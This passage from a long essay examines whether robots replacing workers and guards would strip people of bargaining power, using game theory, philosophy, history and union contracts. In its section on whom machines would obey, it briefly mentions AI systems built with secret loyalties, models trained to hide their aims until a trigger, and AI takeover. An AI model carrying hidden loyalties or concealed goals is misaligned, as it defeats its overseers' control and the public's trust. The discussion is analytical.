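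Bahrain may come closest, because its rulers have long recruited many of their police abroad, and foreigners have fewer ties to the people they control. In 2011 these forces put down a mass uprising after Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent troops and police to support the government. The protesters did not get the elected government they wanted, but Bahraini citizens kept their free public health care, so they did not lose everything the state provided when the uprising was defeated.

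### Can machines do both jobs?

Robots still depend on people to drive, repair and supply them, as Ukraine's army has found. Price may soon stop being the main obstacle to using them. Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and could cost less than $1 an hour if companies made enough of them. The median American security guard earns close to $18 an hour, but the robot could not yet do most of a guard's job.

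It is harder to say whether people would keep any tasks that machines cannot do. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while machines take over the first tasks but collapse before machines have taken over the last. Simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh inspired that model. In a different case they simulated, which Drago and Laine mention, the share of tasks left to people drops sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover.

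Formal models can also give the impression that the loss of power is certain when it follows partly from a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives a fall in human economic power towards zero, where that power is

P = w_h L_h / (w_h L_h + w_a L_a).

Here w_h and L_h are the wage and amount of human labour, and w_a and L_a are the same for AI labour. Power in this sense, P, is people's share of all labour income. If people earn 1 and machines earn 99, P is 1 per cent whether the people are singers or the only technicians who can restart the power stations, although the technicians could demand a much larger share.

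*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the broader complaint that accounts of humans gradually losing power, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave the social mechanisms too vague. The technicians are a good example of what such an account has to explain. Power may collect with the few people the machines still need, and then disappear quite suddenly when another machine can do their job, rather than shrink steadily along with people's share of the work.

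### Whom would the machines obey?

The argument depends on the assumption that when a robot replaces a soldier, its owner makes the decisions the soldier used to make. But the robot might instead obey the law, someone other than its owner, or nobody.

Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government AI follow the law. A robot that refused every unlawful order would be a safeguard, perhaps a better one than frightened conscripts. But such a robot is hard to build, because the law is often unclear and a head of state has legitimate authority over the army. In one scenario Forethought imagines, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which should come first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

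Law-abiding machines would also protect people only as well as the law does. The laws that capped wages in England after the Black Death failed largely because employers broke them to get workers. Machines that strictly enforced those laws would have served landlords as a group very well.

The machines might also obey someone other than their owner. An executive at an AI company could have systems built with a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to others they helped design, including military ones. Researchers have already trained AI models that hide their aims until a signal appears, though Forethought describes deception in current systems as basic and easy to discover. A rival could also hack an army of robots and take it over. The owner would then face the same danger from a supplier or hacker that emperors faced from the Praetorians. Other people would gain little from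 the change of ruler.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments cannot rely on AI agents either. An agent feels no loyalty to a nation or a party, and courts cannot imprison it, so the usual ways of motivating people do not work on it. This is true, but an owner may not need loyalty from a machine, just as a lock keeps people out without being loyal. The owner does need to know how often, and how badly, the machines will fail to follow orders.

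An owner might accept a fairly high risk that robot guards would fail. In the earlier example, ten human guards cost 1,200 to keep loyal and protected a hoard of 10,000. An owner with free robots would do better on average unless the chance of losing everything to them was more than 12 per cent. An owner who also feared for his life would accept much less risk, and might therefore keep some human guards.

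Machines that obeyed nobody would be a disaster for their owners, but they would not restore anyone's bargaining power, because they would need people no more than the owners did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by AI and a takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers, and preventing the first does not by itself prevent the second.

### Votes, laws and generosity

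The simplest reply to the argument is that people would still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, argues that someone must receive the profits from automation, and that people will keep the power to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the money. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, likewise thinks growth and capable democratic governments may reduce the harm.

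Pensioners show how much votes can do. They produce little and guard almost nothing, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old. If robots took over both work and guarding, nearly every voter would be in the same position and would have a strong reason to vote for public support. Elections could then protect people better than they do now, as long as the powerful still honored the results.

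An election result takes effect only if people enforce it. A president who loses has to leave because officials, police and soldiers will no longer obey. If machines do those jobs and obey the president personally, the president can ignore the vote. Courts also depend on enforcement, since a judge who orders an owner to pay a tax relies on others to collect it. Even a government's need for human soldiers doesn't guarantee voting rights, as many French voters lost the right to vote in 1850 under a government that still had that need.

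People can be generous without being forced to. Many give money to strangers who can do nothing for them, and owners could give more easily if machines made them much richer. Whether owners would still care about others once they needed no one depends more on morality and human motives than on robots. Even if they did, the people who lived on their generosity would have no way to make them continue it.

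### The premises that matter most

The argument opens with a claim about history but depends on it less than that placement suggests. If being needed explained only half of what people have won, they could still lose that half. Being needed as taxpayers, customers or admirers wouldn't preserve people's bargaining power, because the powerful mostly need them in those roles for money that comes from work, or for things that many other people could provide. Rival owners are more likely to preserve it, but mainly while votes still matter.

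The loss of bargaining power therefore follows mostly from two premises, that machines can replace both guards and workers and that they obey their owners. The first is not yet true, and it could stay untrue for a long time if a few essential tasks are hard to automate.

Whether people would also lose their income and rights depends on what else protects them. Votes and laws now provide a good deal of protection, and Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that comes from something other than people's work. But votes and laws protect people only if someone enforces them. If the guards can't refuse an order, elections and courts may no longer be able to bind the person who gives it.

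## Cooperation when one side does not need the other

If the powerful needed nobody and no law could bind them, everyone else would depend on their willingness to behave decently. How decently we should expect them to behave depends on why people cooperate. Some philosophers and game theorists have argued that people cooperate because they need one another or can hurt one another. If that is the whole explanation, robots could end cooperation by removing everyone else's bargaining power.

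### A bargain made every week

Suppose an owner and her guard make a new bargain every week. He can stay awake on duty or sleep, and she can pay him in good food or bad. Neither finds out what the other did until the week is over. If both keep the bargain, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each therefore does better that week by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the bargain and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two selfish people who deal only once will both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

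Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times.

Playing repeatedly gives both sides something to lose. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let δ be the weight a player puts on next week's benefit compared with this week's. It is low for someone who is impatient or who expects the arrangement to end soon. Cooperating for good is worth

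R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

where R is the reward of cooperating. Cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), where T is the gain from cheating once and P is the weekly payoff after cooperation has broken down. Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. If the owner then buys robots that guard fairly well, a breakdown hurts her less, so her P rises. In the table, her δ is set at 0.9.

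| Owner's P | Value of cooperating for good | Value of cheating | Lowest δ at which she cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 | 30 | 30.2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | None |

At P = 3 she gains nothing from cooperating, however patient she is. The guard's payoffs have not changed, so he would still cooperate at any δ above 0.5, but cooperation requires both of them.

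He might save the arrangement by accepting worse terms. Suppose he gives her 1 of his 3 at the end of every week in which both cooperate. She then gets 4 from cooperating, and with her P at 2.5 her threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. His own threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because he has less to lose by cheating. As with wages, a substitute can leave the weaker side worse off without ending the relationship.

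People in laboratory experiments partly follow this arithmetic. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices. After each round, the game continued with probability δ. In their first game, 34 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, and 51 per cent did when it was above. By their seventh game, the figures were 14 and 49 per cent. Many people initially cooperated when it was not in their interest, but most of them stopped with experience.

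The threshold is better at predicting when cooperation will fail than when it will succeed, since about half the players still cheated above it. One reason is that they could not be sure what the other player would do. A stricter test requires cooperating to be the better choice even if there is only an even chance that the other side will cooperate. The owner's threshold on that test rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when her P goes from 1 to 2.5. But both players in these experiments had the same payoffs, so the results are only indirect evidence about a relationship in which one side needs the other much less.

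The model also leaves out several things. An owner with robot guards might stop the human guard from leaving, and then his payoff after a breakdown could be far below 1. Other people might refuse to deal with an owner who cheats, though that would worry her only if she needed them. She might also care what happens to the guard. If she counts each unit of his benefit as worth a fifth of a unit of her own, her threshold at P = 2.5 falls from 0.8 to 0.61. Even at P = 3, where selfish cooperation is impossible, she would cooperate if her δ were above 0.78. A fairly small amount of concern therefore makes a large difference, but nothing in the model determines where the concern comes from or whether it would survive the arrival of the robots.

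### Justice among people who can hurt each other

The game also leaves open whether the owner would be doing anything wrong. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made that depend on whether people could threaten each other. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others", so fear of death gives everyone a reason to give up the freedom to attack, provided that others do the same. He thought that nobody had to give it up alone, and that nothing was unjust where no common power could enforce an agreement.

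Robot guards that never sleep would leave fewer openings for a secret plot, and with facial recognition they might break up an alliance against their owner before it could act. The owner would still have to fear her technicians and other robot owners. By Hobbes's reasoning, the owners would have a motive to make peace with one another, but not with anyone else.

Hume thought rulers depended on their soldiers' opinion of them, but he also considered beings who had no such power over anyone. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751; text at Hume Texts Online), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. The laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and they would keep their possessions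 only as long as we allowed it.

Hume's own examples suggest that gentle usage is unreliable. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans had imagined the "Indians" they colonised were in it too, and had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them. Men in many nations had denied women property, and together were strong enough to keep doing so. He thought women usually escaped this by charming individual men into breaking ranks. His account of women's progress is thin, but in it the weak gain rights by finding allies among the strong.

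Hume also thought that justice would be useless if nature gave everybody more than they could want, since nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. His argument requires that when someone seizes a thing, anyone else can reach out and take another like it. Robots may produce plenty of goods without meeting that condition, because if a few people own the robots, everyone else will still have to ask the owners for the goods.

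In *Morals by Agreement* (1986; parts reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004), the philosopher David Gauthier based a complete theory of morality on mutual benefit. Gauthier thought that moral rules were limits on self-interest that selfish people would rationally agree to, because everyone did better under them. People who keep such agreements even when they could cheat also find willing partners more easily. A fair agreement makes the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a share of what that person could hope to gain. In the wage example, this means splitting the surplus equally. When a robot costs 30 a day, no agreement is possible, so on Gauthier's theory neither side has moral duties to the other.

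Gauthier accepted this consequence. He wrote that between unequals, one party may gain most by coercing the other and "would have no reason to refrain". His rule against enriching yourself at someone's expense before the bargaining starts does not protect the weaker party, because it binds only people who may hope to cooperate. He worried that medical technology was transferring more and more to people who lowered the average standard of living. In a footnote, he explained that old people had paid for their care through earlier work. The main difficulty was care for handicapped people that cost more than they could ever produce, an issue "which, understandably, no one wants to face". He was writing about a minority, but if robots did all the work, nearly everybody without robots would be in the same position.

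### Justice without usefulness

In a 1990 reply to Gauthier, which Farrelly also reprinted, Allen Buchanan pointed out that if people who cannot contribute have no rights, as this theory holds, then it wrongs nobody to use them in experiments on pain or to test what bullets do to human tissue. Gauthier could answer that our horror at this is only a feeling, but most people are more certain that such experiments are wrong than they are of any theory about rational bargains.

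Buchanan's other objection, which bears more directly on robots, is that whether somebody can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written contracts, but might have been a good hunter. People choose these arrangements, within limits, and the choice favours some of them over others. A theory that grants rights only to contributors gives no way to judge whether the choice was fair, because it takes the choice as given. Similarly, an owner who automates every job has helped to make other people useless to her, so she can hardly cite their uselessness as the reason she owes them nothing.

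Buchanan argued that basic rights should depend on something about the person, such as needs, and not on the power to help or harm others. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, took a similar position against the political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory is much less harsh than the one Buchanan opposed. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Yet he assumed that they would all be fully cooperating members over a complete life, and he left the question of how to care for people who could not be until after the basic institutions were in place.

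Nussbaum objected that this treats disabled people as an afterthought. She described Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. Disabled people often contribute more than prejudiced people assume, but Nussbaum did not base her argument on this, because a person's claim to care should not depend on how much they contribute. She also denied that dependence is unusual, since everyone begins life unable to survive alone and most people who live long enough become dependent again. Her alternative starts from what people, as needy and social animals, must be able to do and be to live with dignity.

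Other philosophers have tried to derive the same care from self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) presents Lawrence Becker as the optimist among them. He thinks that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would agree to provide for disability, since they or someone they love may become disabled. This reasoning works like insurance, so it persuades only people who might need to claim. An owner of robots may well fear a stroke, but robots or well-paid nurses could look after her, and she has much less reason to fear ending up without robots.

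I find no better way to put the remaining difficulty than as two separate claims.

Buchanan and Nussbaum give good reasons to believe that an owner with robots would still owe other people something. Whether she would act on that obligation is a separate question. Gauthier could be wrong about what she owes and still be right about what a selfish owner would do.

### Where concern for others comes from

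The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought working together changes what people feel they owe each other. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he argued that people in simple societies feel bound to one another because they live and believe alike, and people in modern ones because each does a different job and relies on the rest. He thought exchange alone was not enough, since interests that agree today may clash tomorrow. Regular cooperation also has to produce shared rules of fairness, and he warned that it does not when one side must accept any terms to survive.

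Durkheim's evidence was weak. He claimed that simple societies mostly punish offenders, while specialised ones mostly make them repair the damage. In 1964, Richard Schwartz and James Miller compared 51 societies and found instead that compensation was common in simple societies and that police appeared only where work was highly specialised. But if Durkheim was right about the effects of working together, robots would remove one of the main sources of solidarity and leave people to rely on likeness, such as a shared nation or religion.

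In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), Michael Tomasello and colleagues made a related argument about evolution, proposing that early humans came to depend on finding food together. People who needed a hunting partner had a reason to care whether that partner ate, and anyone who hogged the food would soon hunt alone. Later, as groups competed, people extended this concern to their whole group.

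Experiments with children give the idea some support. In 2011 Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and others reported that three-year-olds who had pulled in a reward together often evened out an unequal split. They did this much less often when the reward was a windfall or when each child had worked separately. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. The children were not calculating whether they would need each other again, so concern that evolved from need can probably persist after the need is gone. But they were most generous to someone they had just worked with, and an owner whose robots do everything will have few such partners.

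The anthropologist Christopher Boehm put more weight on threats. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that hunter-gatherers are equal because they stop anyone who tries to dominate the others. They mock a boastful hunter, ignore a man who gives orders, and walk away from one who persists. In extreme cases they kill him. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a community ambushed a man named /Twi who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and then men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility. Boehm thought hunting weapons had helped keep people equal, because they let a weak man kill a strong one.

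Recent hunter-gatherers may be a poor guide to early ones, and some, such as the fishing peoples of America's north-west coast, had nobles and slaves. Still, Boehm's evidence gives reason to doubt that people are naturally modest about power. If he was right, equality lasted because the group could always overpower its strongest member, but it could not overpower one with an army of robots.

Experiments with money can separate kindness from the fear of refusal. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offer about 40 per cent on average. In the dictator game, the other person has no say, and the average gift is about 28 per cent, according to a review by Christoph Engel (2011). So most of the generosity remains when refusal is impossible. But when John List (2007) let dictators take money from the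 other person as well as give it, most of the giving disappeared.

### People whom nobody needed

Rich societies already spend heavily on people who do little or no work, which seems to show that caring for people does not depend on needing their work. Pensioners are the largest group, and their votes do not fully explain the spending. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared democracies with similar nondemocracies and found that the democracies spent no more on pensions, and perhaps slightly less.

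Dictators may still have had practical reasons to pay pensions. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck was trying to win workers away from the socialists. A government that stopped paying the old would also alarm the workers it still needed. Much of what pensioners receive is therefore a delayed reward for work, as Gauthier thought. People who had never had jobs because robots did the work could not claim pensions on those grounds.

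People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test, because many will never work or vote. Care for them is very old. Archaeologists in northern Vietnam found the skeleton of a young man who lived nearly four thousand years ago. He was paralysed from the waist down and could barely use his arms, yet he survived like this for about ten years, so others must have fed, cleaned and moved him every day. They seem to have gained nothing from it except his company.

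But he probably had relatives, and so do most disabled people today. Sesha's parents are professionals who can pay for a full-time carer. In 1971 an association of parents in Pennsylvania sued the state and won public schooling for children with intellectual disabilities, who could not have brought the case themselves. Nussbaum cites a US government estimate from 1998 that nearly one household in four was caring for a relative or friend over fifty. Politicians who neglect dependent people therefore risk offending many voters and workers.

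The Nazi killing of disabled and mentally ill people fits this explanation well. In 1940 and 1941 the government gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. It selected them using forms that recorded whether a patient could do useful work and had visitors. Relatives became suspicious, and on 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He asked what would happen to the old, and to soldiers who came home disabled, if the state could kill unproductive people. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, when he needed soldiers and the support of their families.

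Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, since the programme had roughly met its original target. Doctors and nurses also went on killing patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation. The bishop acted from conviction, at risk to his life. But his argument appealed to people the government needed, which may be why the government could not simply arrest him.

Compassion alone sometimes moves people to help. When Romania's dictatorship fell in December 1989, foreign journalists filmed children, many of them disabled, whom the state had kept in filthy institutions. Strangers across Europe and America, who needed nothing from these children, sent money, drove lorries of supplies to Romania and adopted thousands of them. But this help came only after years of neglect, and only because the government that had hidden the institutions was gone.

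Disabled people and pensioners now have relatives, carers and fellow citizens whose work and votes the powerful need. If robots replaced both workers and guards, most of those supporters would lose their leverage at once. A robot owner might still look after her parents, her friends and perhaps her former employees, but most people have no robot owner in their family.

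## Good treatment and bargaining while people are still needed

People still have time to settle their terms before robots can replace them, and owners can act early too. Rushkoff based his advice to the five investors on the claims that kindness makes guards loyal and that fairness, in everything from supply chains and the environment to the distribution of wealth, makes a collapse less likely. The investors were amused but did not believe they could affect the future.

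### Does kindness make people loyal?

Economists study the claim about kindness as "gift exchange." In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982), George Akerlof started from a group of young women who recorded customers' payments at an American utility company. The company expected 300 entries an hour, but the women averaged 353 for no extra pay. Akerlof argued that they did the extra work in return for better treatment than the company had to give them.

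Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl (1993) tested in a laboratory whether workers repay generous wages with more effort. Some players, acting as firms, offered wages. Others accepted them and then chose an effort between 0.1 and 1, knowing that effort cost them money and that nobody could punish them for slacking. Selfish players would have settled on a wage of about 30 and an effort of 0.1. The actual averages were 72 and 0.4. Paying more was profitable for firms, whose earnings (126 minus the wage, all multiplied by the effort) come to 21.6 at these averages, compared with 9.6 in the selfish case.

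Paying more than promised worked less well among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Uri Gneezy and John List (2006) hired students to enter library data for an advertised $12 an hour, and told some of them on arrival that they would get $20. The better-paid students entered about 27 per cent more books in the first 90 minutes, but after that there was no significant difference. Their pay was 67 per cent higher, so the library got less work per dollar even at the start. Only 19 students took part, but Gneezy and List found the same pattern when they doubled the pay of door-to-door fundraisers, who collected more before lunch but not after it.

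Employers may get more work from people by giving them a present than by giving them extra money. Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe (2012) paid people €36 to catalogue books for three hours. An unexpected extra €7 made little difference, but a gift-wrapped flask worth €7 raised output by about a quarter for the full three hours. Most people said they would rather have the cash, so they were probably responding to the trouble somebody had taken over the flask. This favours Rushkoff's advice to encourage family feeling instead of raising pay.

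Police and guards also respond to how they are treated. Alexandre Mas (2006) studied New Jersey police whose pay disputes went to arbitration. In the months after the ruling, officers who lost made fewer arrests than officers who won, and reported crime rose.

But typing and arrests are easy tests of loyalty, because disloyalty there only means slacking a little. In the earlier calculation, goodwill worth 60 halved the pay needed to keep a guard from seizing the owner's hoard, and no experiment has shown that kindness can create that much goodwill. Treating guards like family could even backfire. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2003) found that soldiers in the American Civil War deserted less when the men in their company were similar to one another, and that this mattered more than belief in the cause. Guards who become a family may be loyal mainly to each other, and their trust in each other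 would make them far more dangerous to the owner.

### Does fairness remove the danger?

Rushkoff's list of possible disasters included environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, an unstoppable virus and a computer hack. Fairer business practices might help with the first two but would do little about a virus.

The claim has some support in the case of unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots, demonstrations and general strikes in European countries from 1919 to 2008 became more common when governments cut spending. Governments often cut spending in bad times, which cause unrest by themselves, but Ponticelli and Voth found the link even after allowing for economic growth.

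The investors were right to doubt that any one of them could change much alone, but they could change more together. Suppose 1,000 owners would each lose 1,000 in a collapse, and each can spend 10 on fairer terms for other people. If all of them spend it, the chance of collapse falls by 10 percentage points, which reduces each owner's expected loss by 100. If only one does, the chance falls by 0.01 percentage points, which reduces that owner's expected loss by only 0.1. A selfish owner therefore leaves the spending to the others, even though all of them would be better off if everyone spent. Owners could solve this problem by working together to support a tax that all of them had to pay.

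### When the owner no longer needs to be kind

Rushkoff was appealing to the investors' interests when he called good treatment their "best bet". An owner who treats his guards well only to stay safe has no reason to continue once robots can protect him. Guards can foresee this, and a guard who expects the good treatment to end will value it less now.

Henry Ford's career suggests that people would be right to worry about becoming easier to replace. In January 1914 he roughly doubled basic pay at his Detroit car factory, to five dollars a day. In 1913 he had hired nearly four men for every job to keep it filled. Within a year of the raise, he was hiring only about one for every two jobs. Ford presented the raise as a share in the profits and sent investigators to workers' homes to see if they deserved it. By 1937, after years of high unemployment, workers were much easier to replace. That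 May, men from Ford's own security force beat up union organisers outside his River Rouge plant.

Withdrawing good treatment can also do more harm than never having offered it. In another library experiment, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013) told people to expect about €15 an hour. Those who then got €20 worked no harder than those who got €15, but those who got €10 did over a fifth less work.

The best reply to this objection is that living or working together for years changes what people want. Gautam Rao (2019) found a good test in Delhi, where the government made elite private schools admit poor children. Rich pupils with poor classmates became more generous to the poor and more willing to volunteer for charities, and they discriminated less. They had nothing to gain from the poor children. But they were young, and they shared a classroom with the poor children as equals, unlike an owner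 and a guard.

Even if the reply is right, it protects few people. An owner might get to know a few dozen guards well enough to keep caring about them, but his robots could replace thousands of people he has never met, and those people need terms that do not depend on his feelings.

### What the dockworkers sold

American West Coast dockworkers had a union strong enough to negotiate such terms. By the late 1930s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had limited each crane load to 2,100 pounds. It also kept eight men in a ship's hold where two or four would usually do. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

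In the 1950s lorries and trains began to take coastal cargo away from ships, and the leaders of the West Coast longshoremen's union feared that the government would step in. They decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that the men held in their work rules (Keesling, 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*).

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to introduce machines, set larger loads wherever the method of work had changed, and cut the hold crew to four. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer could set the number and the men would keep working while the dispute continued. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that they ran jointly with the union. The fund paid for early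 retirement and guaranteed men who lost work to the changes pay for a minimum number of hours each week. An unlawful stoppage would cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

The guarantee covered only men already fully registered. More than a third of those who voted opposed the deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the docks, complained that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" that it had inherited.

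Keesling's figures from the employers' records show the effect over the next 17 years.

| | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled, million tons | 19.8 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked, millions | 23.8 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.83 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | about $5 | $3.31 |

Consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so the men who stayed did very well. But the amount of work fell by half, even though the amount of cargo nearly tripled.

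The employers gained even more than the workers. Carlsson estimates that they had saved about $200 million by 1966, while the workers had gained about $29 million. Keesling put the savings since 1960 at nearly $4.1 billion, but that figure compares the hours actually worked with the hours the same cargo would have needed at 1960 speeds. Much of that cargo would have been too expensive to ship at those speeds.

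The pay guarantee turned out to be the weakest part of the bargain. Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, so the men did not need it, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left. The union paid most of this out as bonuses of $1,200 a man, and the new contract dropped the guarantee before containers arrived in large numbers.

In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike that closed the ports for a total of 134 days. According to *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics report, they won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for partially registered men. They also won a tax on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down within months. Carlsson thinks the final terms were little better than the employers' first offer. The Bureau's account suggests otherwise, since the union had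 rejected that offer mainly because it lacked job security. Either way, the dockworkers could strike for a new guarantee only because employers still needed them to load and unload the containers.

In 2002 the union made a similar trade, letting employers bring in new technology in exchange for a job until retirement for every unionised dockworker, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. At least 400 clerks would lose their positions and retrain for other work. The union would once again shrink as its members retired.

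The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, has preferred to keep automation out. An earlier six-year contract ruled out fully automated terminals in return for higher productivity, according to the trade journal AJOT. In October 2024 the union's 45,000 members struck for three days, and the union and employers reached a tentative deal the following January, according to Fortune (2025). The new contract raised pay by 62 per cent over six years and kept the ban on equipment that works without any human involvement, but it let employers install partly automated cranes if they hired people to go with them. It runs until September 2030, when the ban will lapse unless the union wins it again.

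### Bargaining over AI in 2026

Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), told the union's convention in June 2026 that AI and humanoid robots were a "profound threat". The Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat* reported that protection against automation would be central to the union's talks with the big Detroit carmakers in 2028. Fain gave no detailed demands, but he said wages should rise in line with productivity.

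That principle would not protect jobs. Suppose 1,000 people who earn 70 a day build 500 cars a day, and the company then brings in machines that let 500 people build the same number. Output per worker has doubled, so pay rises to 140. The wage bill is still 70,000 a day, but half the jobs are gone. The dockworkers' agreement had much the same result.

Some UAW members were already thinking about jobs more than pay. General Motors had put about 50 collaborative robots, which work beside people, into its Factory ZERO plant in Detroit. It had also laid off 1,300 workers there in March because its electric cars were selling slowly. The president of the union's local branch said the company should bring people back instead of bringing in robots, according to the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*. Fifty robots can't have replaced 1,300 people, but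 they may reduce the number who return.

UNITE HERE, the North American hotel and casino workers' union, has more experience of bargaining over technology. It described its approach in a September 2026 report, which Harrison (2026) summarised for a left-wing newspaper in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*. Housekeepers used to choose the order they cleaned rooms in. An app then began sending them to one room at a time, so they had to push heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors.

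A multi-year contract can't list every app invented during its term, so the union bargained for a procedure. Employers must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does, and negotiate before they use it. Jobs that the technology creates stay in the union, and displaced workers get training, severance pay and the right to return if jobs open up. The union began this programme in 2018, as Aramayo told a US Senate committee, and won some of the terms through a strike of more than 100 days at Marriott hotels. The terms covered about a quarter of its members by the end of 2019 and cover about two-thirds now. The evidence that they work comes mainly from the union, but it includes arbitration awards to cocktail servers, which made automatic drink dispensers unprofitable.

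The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, wants more workers to be able to bargain like this. Its paper *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. It urges Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions. The institute's earlier paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also asked Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. American employers often have to bargain over the effects of a business decision but not over the decision itself.

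### Seats on the board

Workers with seats on a company's board can learn about a machine before the company orders it. German law gives workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many medium-sized companies. In August 1994 Germany dropped this rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before and shortly after the change.

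Worker seats on company boards did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits. Firms with them outsourced less and had more capital per worker. The higher capital counts against the holdup theory, which predicts that owners will invest less when workers have more power. It also suggests that board seats may not keep machines out, since more capital per worker can mean more machines. Workers with a third of the votes can argue against a decision, but they don't have enough votes to block it.

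Workers may still affect which machines a company buys. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger worker rights encourage firms to choose AI that adds to people's skills, using the German company Deutsche Telekom as a case study. Less outsourcing also helps, because it keeps work among people the union already represents.

### Guards, technicians and people without jobs

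A machine usually affects people outside the union too. The 1960 agreement left out dockworkers without full registration, and in 1972 those with partial registration got half the guarantee.

Subcontracting leaves people out in a similar way. Since March 2026, South Korean law has required companies to bargain with their subcontractors' workers over conditions the companies effectively control. Fain went further, imagining the UAW striking Ford to help UAW members at a university, because Ford has more to lose. US law generally forbids unions to strike one employer to put pressure on another, but unions can arrange for their contracts to expire together and then legally strike at the same time. Delegates at the convention voted to work towards such a strike on 1 May 2028. They also raised strike pay to $550 a week and set aside $100 million for organising and bargaining, according to the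 UAW (2026).

US law deliberately makes it harder for guards to join unions with other workers. Since 1947 it has barred the labour board from certifying a union for guards if the union also admits other workers, because employers wanted guards who would protect the plant during a strike. A mixed union can still represent guards if their employer agrees, and the Service Employees International Union has organised many of them this way. American soldiers may not form unions. German soldiers can join an association that lobbies over their pay and conditions, but they can't strike.

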